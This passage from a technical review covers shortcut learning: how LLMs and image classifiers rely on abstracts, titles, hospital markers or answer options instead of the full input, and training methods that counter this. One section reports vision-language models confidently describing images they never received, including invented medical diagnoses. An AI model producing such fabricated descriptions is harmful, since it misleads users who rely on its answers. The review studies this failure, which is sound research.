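Prompted models can follow the text very closely when the task is clear. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. The models had to answer in one word whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome its investigators set out to measure, and 146 of the trials (58.4%) had.

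The study removed information in stages, then reversed the reported results. Editors changed the statements about the primary endpoint so that a successful trial appeared to have failed, or the other way round, and changed as little else as possible. They had to edit the results and conclusions of every abstract, but only 13 titles. The last version paired the reversed abstract with the original article's DOI, a permanent identifier that a model might associate with the real result.

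| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed title and abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed title and abstract, with original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The figures are accuracies, and in the last two rows the correct answer is the reversed one. Titles alone were surprisingly useful. Some titles state the result, and a model may also recognise a famous trial or know that a type of treatment usually works. If Windisch had stopped there, a reader might have concluded that the models identified the trials from their titles and barely needed the abstracts.

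The reversed abstracts rule out memory as the main explanation. A model that answered from memory would have given the original answer and been wrong nearly every time, but all three models changed their answers to fit the new text. GPT-5.2 was slightly more accurate on the reversed abstracts than on the real ones, possibly because the reversed abstracts were clearer about the outcome of the primary endpoint than some of the originals.

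The evidence that models remember trials from their DOIs is weaker. Always answering "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time, which is within the 95% confidence intervals for both Gemini and Claude (57% to 69%). Still, each model was right more than half of the time on both successful and unsuccessful trials, so the DOI carried some information. Windisch points out that the models needn't have remembered the trials, because a DOI can reveal the publisher, the journal and sometimes the year.

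Adding the original DOI to a reversed abstract had little effect. The clearest difference was for failed trials whose reversed abstracts reported success. Claude recognised 92% of these without the DOI and 90% with it, a difference of about two trials out of 104.

These results are strong evidence that the models used the abstract's statement of the outcome, but finding an explicit statement is much easier than judging quality. The experiment also didn't include full papers, so it can't show whether the models would detect a contradiction between an abstract and the body. To test this with the same method, researchers could reverse the result only in the abstract of one copy of a paper and only in the body of another, then see which change affects the model's answer. A model that follows the abstract both times may still have taken the body into account, but it probably overlooked the body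 if it never mentions the conflict.

### Reviews with access to the whole paper

Written criticisms can also show which parts of a paper a model has used, because a valid criticism of a calculation or a piece of code can hardly come from the abstract. Kim and colleagues collected 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some from the official human reviewers and some from models. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

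The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They worked as agents that could open files, run commands and search the web over many steps. They had the manuscript as first submitted, with any supplementary files, figures and code. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't find the published version or the human reviews. Each model could make up to five criticisms and had to support them with quotations.

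| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Correct, significant and well supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure, by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models scored about the same as that reviewer. The limit of five criticisms may have helped the models, because the human reviews averaged 8.8 and could include minor points that lowered their rate. The models were also wrong more often.

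The scientists' comments leave little doubt that the models used material far beyond the abstract. In 28 comments, they praised a model for inspecting the submitted code. One physicist's paper gave a formula that could describe two different calculations, and GPT-5.2 compared the formula with the code and pointed out that readers couldn't tell which calculation had been used. In another 15 comments, the scientists praised models for noticing inconsistencies between sections, such as a mismatch between the abstract and the results.

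In 37 of the comments, however, a scientist objected that a model had described something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The manuscript described the correction over several lines and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues think such errors occur because an agent that has opened many files runs out of room in its context window and replaces earlier text with a summary, but they didn't test this. The comments were voluntary, so the count doesn't measure how often these errors occur.

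GPT-4o made a similar mistake in the Sheffield study, where it criticised abstracts for omitting details that the full article supplied. In that study the model never received the missing information, whereas here it had access to the information but didn't use it. Supplying a full paper therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use all of it.

The experiment doesn't include reviews of the same papers based on abstracts alone, so it doesn't show what share of the good criticisms depended on the body. It also concerns criticisms, while most of the studies above concern scores. A model could find a real flaw on page 12 and still give a score that depends mainly on how important the work sounded in the abstract.

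### When the reasons follow the score

A model's comments and its score are less closely linked than a written review makes them appear. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, asked three older open models to review 98 publications in allied health professions, each with private reports by two to four specialists. They then repeated the task, giving each model the specialists' score as guidance. With full texts, the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, matched the specialists' score for 64% of the publications without guidance and 84% with it.

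When Preiss and Yang suggested each of the four possible scores in turn, the models' final score matched the suggested one in only 32% of cases, so the models weren't simply copying it. But when a suggested score raised a final score that had been too low, the text of the review usually became more positive too. The paper was the same, so the change in the stated reasons came from the suggested score. A review that discusses a study's methods therefore doesn't prove that the methods determined its score.

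Preiss and Yang also checked how many of the specialists' points appeared in the models' reviews, counting a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. For publications that a model had first underrated, its reviews covered the specialists' positive points well, averaging 0.76 to 0.79. For publications that it had first overrated, coverage of the specialists' negative points averaged only 0.20 to 0.24, and was even lower for weaknesses in method and rigour. These figures are approximate because another language model, Qwen3-32B, did the matching.

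The models also criticised the publications, but often for different reasons. More than half of their negative points concerned the amount of evidence or how far the findings would generalise, compared with 36% of the specialists'. The specialists were four times as likely to object that the work would have little practical impact. Authors often acknowledge a small sample but seldom write that their study won't matter. Langfeldt and colleagues noticed the same pattern at Sheffield, where the models praised the influence of a study that a human reviewer judged unlikely to be noteworthy outside the place where it was carried out.

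Adopting the authors' view of a paper is a separate problem from relying on its abstract. A model can use every section and still adopt that view, because authors argue for their work's importance in the introduction and discussion as well as the abstract. The full text gives such a model more of the authors' case, which may be one reason why full-text access raises scores without making them more accurate.

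### Tests on newer models

The direct comparisons of abstracts with full papers mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, apart from the two open models in the study of 73,489 articles. Newer models handle long texts better, so the finding that full text adds little may not hold for them.

Kim and colleagues tested some later models as reviewers. They built a benchmark from 78 papers, using another model instead of the scientists to judge the criticisms. On criticisms that two scientists had each rated, the judging models agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. The benchmark measures precision (the share of a model's criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported) and recall (the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the model also makes).

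| Model | Most criticisms allowed | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 75.5 | 38.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 71.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 88.9 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 93.8 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 95.5 | 42.3 |

The later versions were not clearly better. GPT-5.4 made fewer criticisms than GPT-5.2 and was right more often, but it found fewer of the problems that human reviewers had raised. When Kim and colleagues allowed it up to 15 criticisms, its recall rose by more than half and its precision didn't fall. The limit on review length had therefore caused many of its apparent misses.

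In the main experiment, a second human reviewer repeated only about 26% of the first reviewer's criticisms. People who have read the whole paper also miss most of what their colleagues notice, so low recall isn't necessarily a sign of shallow reading either.

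## When does leaning on part of the input cause failures on new data?

A model that judges papers mainly by their abstracts will do well as long as the abstracts represent the research fairly. Relying on any surrogate feature causes errors mainly when the feature points to a different answer than the full content does. The damage on new data therefore depends on how often this happens and how strongly the model relies on the surrogate.

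Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when a cue agrees with the full content, but only 40% of the time when the two conflict. If they agree in 95% of cases, the model's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. If they agree in only half, its accuracy is 69%.

A second model that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the cue agrees with the content, would score about five points lower on the first collection. But it would score higher on any collection where the cue agrees with the content in less than 86% of cases. An ordinary test score doesn't show which model to choose, because it averages over both kinds of case in whatever proportion the test set contains.

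Even when the cue agrees with the correct label on 95% of papers, most of the first model's errors fall on the other 5%. Among 1,000 papers, it makes 19 errors on the 950 where the cue agrees and 30 on the 50 where it conflicts. If those 50 are mostly careful studies with modest abstracts, the model underrates such studies despite its high average accuracy.

### Which correlations are spurious?

Some cues are more likely than others to keep predicting the right answer on new data. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares the words "pizza" and "amazing" in the review "the pizza was amazing". If most reviewers like pizza, both words predict a positive review. But changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza than one that uses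 "amazing" as an insult.

In Eisenstein's toy model, half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and α sets how strongly the dish correlates with sentiment. A fraction (1 + α)/2 of the pizza reviews are positive, so 90% are positive when α is 0.8. In a region where α is −0.8, only 10% are, and a model that learned the first pattern will usually be wrong if it relies on the dish.

Gardner and colleagues argued that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task, since the surrounding words can always change what the word implies. Eisenstein thinks this standard is too broad, because a word may predict the label by helping to determine it. A word can also help determine the label without predicting it. If "isn't" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, it carries no information about the label on its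 own, yet removing it from a review reverses the meaning. Statistics from the dataset can't show whether a word helps determine the label, so someone has to judge that from knowledge of the subject.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw the line differently. They define two probabilities for a feature:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if something else replaced the feature.
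- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

"Necessity" here means how much the right answer depends on a feature, not how well models do without it. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the words around it rather than predict a contradiction whenever it appears.

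By this definition even "amazing" is slightly spurious, because "hardly amazing" is not praise. Joshi and colleagues concede that a strict reading would make almost every feature in language spurious, but their distinction still helps in choosing a test. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes two kinds. Invariance tests change something that shouldn't matter and check that the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity tests make a small change that should reverse the prediction. An invariance test suits the director's name, but it would penalise a model for correctly changing its prediction when "not" is added or removed.

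A paper's title could belong in either category, depending on the task. Titles plausibly help cause citations, since researchers often decide from a title whether to open a paper. If so, a better title would bring the same paper more citations, and a citation forecaster should take the title into account. By contrast, rewriting a title or abstract after an experiment can't change how rigorously the researchers ran it.

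A causal link can also weaken over time. For example, titles might affect citations less if researchers began to find papers through software that searches full texts. So even if titles and abstracts turned out to be responsible for ForeCite's decline on newer papers, the decline would not prove that ForeCite had learned a non-causal cue.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides some of the most detailed evidence of harmful shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They then tested the networks on images from a third system in Indiana. Mount Sinai's images were labelled with pneumonia in 34.2% of cases, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network that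 could recognise the hospital would have a strong clue to the label.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images showed, achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained on images from both hospitals achieved 0.931 on the same test set, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

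Much of that gap comes from an inflated first score. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, because recognizing the hospital doesn't help it rank patients from the same hospital. It did about as well in Indiana as it did within the hospitals that supplied its training data. The 0.931 would still have badly misled anyone who expected the same score in a new hospital.

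A further experiment gives better evidence that the hospital cue can do harm. Zech and colleagues assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
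| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on images from Indiana. The evidence for the drop in Indiana is weaker than the evidence for the improvement, because only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 images showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for its best and worst results overlap.

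Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue is the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show which side is left or right, since hospitals use different styles. But an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would leave most of the information about the hospital in place.

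Training at a single hospital wouldn't necessarily remove cues about where an X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

### COVID-19 and image borders

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their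 predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted side markers, image edges and shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, which multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners multiplied its odds by about 700. Each edit had a significantly larger effect than altering random patches of the same size. These edits show that the networks used the cues, though a few examples can't show how often the cues determined the prediction.

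DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the Spanish images were harder to classify. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs of disease, so they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler models. Networks trained on the Spanish data had a similar problem in the other direction.

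But a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relied on positioning could still do well on the outside data. An out-of-distribution test exposes only the cues that stop working in that distribution.

Zech and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a network could identify collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tubes doctors insert to treat them. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube, so the network might pass tests at many hospitals. It might then fail in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

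These problems have outlasted the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable imaging models. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but sharpness and contrast are only two of the possible cues. Checks for such cues are still not routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* tested a COVID-19 classifier at an independent hospital, but reports that it did not test the effect of markers or borders, or of masking the areas outside the lungs.

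Newer networks can also use one disease as a cue for another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image editor that adds a chosen condition to a real X-ray while keeping the patient's other anatomy much the same. They edited X-rays without abnormal findings and tested four existing models on the results. Adding a single condition changed every model's predictions for the other conditions. Even for Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points.

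Some of these changes may be justified. Radiologists who examined the edited images found that, for most conditions, 35% to 50% of them also showed an unrequested enlargement of the heart. A model would be right to predict an enlarged heart in those images. But this can't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs raised the predicted chance of a hernia, so the models probably treated signs of general illness as evidence for specific diseases.

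### Claims without evidence, questions without pictures

Similar failures appeared in language tasks at about the same time. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster and colleagues studied FEVER, a task in which a model decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim. Classifiers that saw only the claims were competitive with models that also saw the evidence, partly because people who wrote false claims favoured phrases such as "did not". Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so the claim alone could not indicate the answer. Models trained on FEVER were much less accurate on this test.

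Current models can do far better when the evidence is explicit. They did so with the reversed cancer trials in Windisch's experiment, although that task was simpler than checking a claim against several passages.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal et al., 2018) directly changed how often a shortcut agrees with the correct answer. It rearranged an existing dataset of questions about pictures so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing. For example, "tennis" could be the usual answer to questions about sports in training, and another sport the usual answer in testing. Models that had done well on the original split did much worse on the new one, which suggests that they had relied on answer frequencies more than on the pictures.

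### Models that describe missing images

Today's vision-language models learn from far more varied data, but they can still answer questions about pictures they haven't received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. They call this the mirage effect. Adding the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

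Models that answer without the image can fail in ordinary use, because uploads fail and software drops attachments. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, its answers included heart attacks and melanomas, and diseases outnumbered normal findings.

The problem also occurs when an image is present but useless. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 examples that included unrelated, blank and noisy images. By their measure, between 57.3% and 75.0% of the models' answers lacked relevant visual support. A separate detector that compared the question with the image before releasing an answer cut the rate to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that further training eliminated the effect for blank images, but not entirely for wrong images of the right kind, such as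 another patient's scan. The model also sometimes declined to answer about valid images.

### How much do these models use the images they have?

A model that invents a description of a missing image may still use real images when it has them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. Comparing answers with and without the image can't show this either, because the model may be able to get the same answer from the question.

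Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without images. This figure overstates the role of shortcuts because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep about 71% of its accuracy.

They also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. Without any images, it beat all the leading multimodal models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is flawed, since the wording and structure of the questions reveal many answers. But like any partial-input baseline, it provides little evidence about whether another model uses those cues when it has the X-ray.

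A later step in the same research provides better evidence on that point. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. They then compared the models' accuracy with images on the full benchmark and on what remained:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
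|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, all three models had been wrong every time without the images but were right 67% to 73% of the time with them. They must have used the images to answer many of these questions, even though they had answered 45% to 50% of the full benchmark correctly without images. The benchmark's makers had already tried to remove questions that text alone could answer.

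On MicroVQA, by contrast, the models' accuracy on the remaining questions was close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The models may have been unable to use the microscope images, but the filter also keeps any question that is exceptionally hard or has a faulty answer key, which could also explain the low scores.

Models also seem to differ in how much images help them. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the full MicroVQA correctly without images and 69% with them, while GPT-5.1 rose from 44% to 62%.

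Prompt wording also affects such tests. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it usually did worse than when they asked the original question without mentioning the missing image. In MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that the warning makes the model answer more cautiously and use fewer hidden cues. Whatever the reason, benchmark makers who screen questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some that it can answer from the text alone.

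### Answers without the question

Text-only benchmarks have a similar weakness. In a multiple-choice test, the question ought to be essential, but *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that language models shown only the answer options beat the most-common-answer baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question:

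| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |

MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to make MMLU harder. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models are easier to tell from correct ones, which would explain why models can guess more of the new version's answers from the options alone. Cleaning a benchmark can also make this problem worse. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected partly because models found it harder to answer without the question, but the fine-tuned model scored 93% on it without the question, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

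These cues are flaws in the benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues note that a model won't necessarily exploit them when it is also given the question. Before they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the answer options alone.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested reliance on the answer options more directly. They searched six commonsense datasets for questions that could share the same two options but have different answers. For instance, two questions might both offer "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" correct for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that looks only at the options can't get more than half of these questions right on average. They built 820 such questions and gave them to 12 language models, which ranked almost the same as on the original questions (rank correlation 0.88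 or 0.91, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt).

They conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to the options. That is fair for ranks, because the test rules out a model that relied on the options much more than the others did. But if all 12 models relied on the options to a similar degree, their accuracy could fall while their ranking stayed the same.

Models also use real knowledge to get some answers right without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. The study also examined the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. These models sometimes used superficial cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, eliminated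 false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to infer the question on ARC, their guess matched the real one in 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as weak evidence. It can still help to find bad questions. In one question about what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, the correct option was the only one not found in a kitchen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the options, picked it, and its reasoning cited this difference. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "gas stove", the model could no longer get the answer without the question.

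In a few cases, reliance on the answer options is a more plausible explanation for the scores models get when the question is included. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. The gap widened noticeably when they reasoned first, so the same model may depend on the question much more when it reasons than when it answers immediately.

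### A shallow rule that uses both sentences

A model can use every part of its input and still follow a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, demonstrated this in natural language inference with a test called HANS. They suspected that models assume a premise supports any hypothesis made from the same words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies it too. A model has to read both sentences to apply the rule, so partial-input baselines and swaps can miss it.

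The training data favored this rule. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it, so it held in 89% of them. About half of the contradicting examples had a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could learn a separate negation rule for those.

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right on the pairs where the rules work, but on the other half their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT did somewhat better on some of these sentence types, such as 39% on those with two people joined by "and", but it scored 0% when the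 subject and object had swapped places.

Later models improved, and part of the remaining failure may have a different cause. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MNLI examples that also had a high overlap between the sentences. These are accuracies on examples where the premise does not support the hypothesis:

| Model | HANS (%) | Similar MNLI examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9 | 82.5 |
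| RoBERTa-large | 56.2 | 93.6 |

A model that always followed the overlap rule would do badly on both sets. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires models to handle passive sentences and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI. A model may use more than overlap to judge familiar sentences but rely on overlap when it can't interpret an unfamiliar one.

Knowing how often a shortcut gives the right answer on new data is not enough to predict a model's accuracy there. On the MNLI examples, BERT-base was right 96.4% of the time when the overlap rule worked and 82.5% when it didn't. At those rates, its accuracy on HANS, where the rule works half the time, would have been about 89%. It was 56%, because the HANS examples where the rule fails were of a kind that was rare in BERT's training data.

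## Which training methods make a network use the whole input?

To make a network use more of its input, researchers can hide or swap parts of the training examples, change how much each example counts, or adjust the network after training. One such adjustment is to switch off the attention heads that carry a shortcut, but researchers have to find those heads first. Most of the other methods also depend on knowing what the shortcut is.

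### Hiding whole sections at random

Hull and Bihlo propose "section-wise dropout" as future work but did not test it. Each time the network receives a training paper, the method hides each section with some probability, and the network forecasts from the rest. At test time, the network receives the whole paper. The method needs no extra labels and little extra computation. If it hid the title and the abstract independently, each with probability one half, both would be missing about a quarter of the time. ForeCite's ablations do not include this condition.

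The closest test on documents comes from web search. In *Neural Ranking Models with Multiple Document Fields*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2017) trained a network to rank web pages using five fields: the title, the web address, the body, the text of links to the page, and past queries that led people to click on it. These queries were the most useful field, but only 73% of pages had any. To keep the network from depending on them too much, the researchers dropped whole fields at random during training.

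On a 0-to-1 measure of the top result's quality, dropout raised the score from 0.486 to 0.491. In a version of the network without clicked queries, the gain was only 0.001, which was not statistically significant. Dropout therefore helped a little when one field dominated. The scores cover all pages together, so they can't show whether the network relied less on clicked queries when they were available.

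Most other tests involve multimodal models, which combine inputs such as text, sound and video. In *Negative Co-learning to Positive Co-learning with Aggressive Modality Drop*, Magal, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise emotions from language, audio and video, then tested it on language alone. It scored 27%, compared with 45% for a network trained only on language, and predicted "neutral" every time. When the researchers hid the audio and video 80% of the time during training, the score rose to 47%. Hiding them more often lowered the score.

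Dropout can also lower accuracy on complete inputs. *AffectVerse* (2026), another system for recognising emotions, measured this trade-off at three dropout rates:

| Dropout rate | Loss on complete inputs (%) | Gap between complete and incomplete inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | about 1.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.66 |

A moderate dropout rate removed most of the gap, with a small drawback. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025), a study of incomplete medical data, reported similar results. When only 25% of the training cases were complete, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 0.38 with standard training and 0.44 with dropout. The study's own, more elaborate method reached 0.46. However, *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) compared three elaborate methods with a simple baseline on medical data with missing inputs, and none reliably outperformed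 it.

### Why hiding a section may not reduce reliance on it

A network trained with dropout can learn to work without a section and still rely on it when it is present. If the library in the earlier example hides half of its training titles, the network must learn to read the methods sections of those papers, but it could still use the word "randomised" whenever it sees a title. The network would then be right about 90% of papers with titles and all papers without them.

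Errors on papers with titles push the network somewhat towards using the methods section every time. If titles had been perfectly reliable in training, nothing would have pushed it to use the methods section when a title was present. It would then pass a test in which researchers deleted the titles, but mislabel every randomised trial from the journal that keeps study design out of its titles.

*MiMIC* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that search text and images. Work on missing inputs is meant to limit the damage they cause, but a model that relies too heavily on one input can perform badly even when it has them all.

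Dropout could still reduce reliance on shortcuts indirectly, because it makes the network learn features of the body that it might otherwise miss. It also makes deletion tests easier to interpret, since the network has already seen incomplete papers in training. Researchers would have to swap sections between complete papers to find out whether reliance has changed.

Some methods directly target how much the network relies on each input. During training, *MSCR* (2026) replaces each input in turn with one from another example and measures how much the prediction changes. It penalises these changes, especially the largest, and also requires the combined prediction to beat predictions from single inputs by a set margin. Other methods adjust the gradients to keep the input learned fastest from dominating. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*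 (2026) criticises these methods because they generally don't change how the network combines its inputs.

Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* that a network can lose the useful features of one input when that input's noisy features share neurons with useful features of another. Their remedy separates the two sets of features. If something similar happens between an abstract and a body, balancing the gradients might not be enough to make the network use both.

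### Hiding the topic of a paper

Sometimes the misleading cue is a type of word, which researchers can hide without removing the whole section. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) used 166,192 articles to train and test classifiers for a task much like the library's. The classifiers identify study designs and publication types from the title, abstract and details such as keywords. An existing classifier had missed a randomised trial of eye anaesthetics, even though the text contained "randomized" and "prospective".

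The researchers suspected that the classifier relied too much on topics. In half of the training articles, they replaced the names of drugs, diseases, body parts and similar terms with general markers such as "CHEMICAL". For the test, they replaced every such term with a different one of the same type, then deleted, inserted and swapped random words. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall:

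| Training | Ordinary articles | Altered articles | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.668 | 0.573 | 11.25 |
| Masked terms | 0.668 | 0.601 | 11.25 |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 19.8 |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | about 19.8 |

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the article's topic from the network's internal representation, while the network is trained to make that prediction harder. It took much longer and, by itself, barely helped on altered articles. Masking nearly halved the loss for randomised trials, from 0.192 to 0.101. Masking the terms in every training article gave worse results on both ordinary and altered articles than masking them in half of the training articles, probably because topics carry some useful information.

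The test altered the same kinds of terms that the training had masked, so it is good evidence that the network depended less on topics, but it provides little evidence about other cues, such as the journal's name. The method also required a medical vocabulary to find the terms and a judgement that they don't determine a study's design.

### Training on swapped examples

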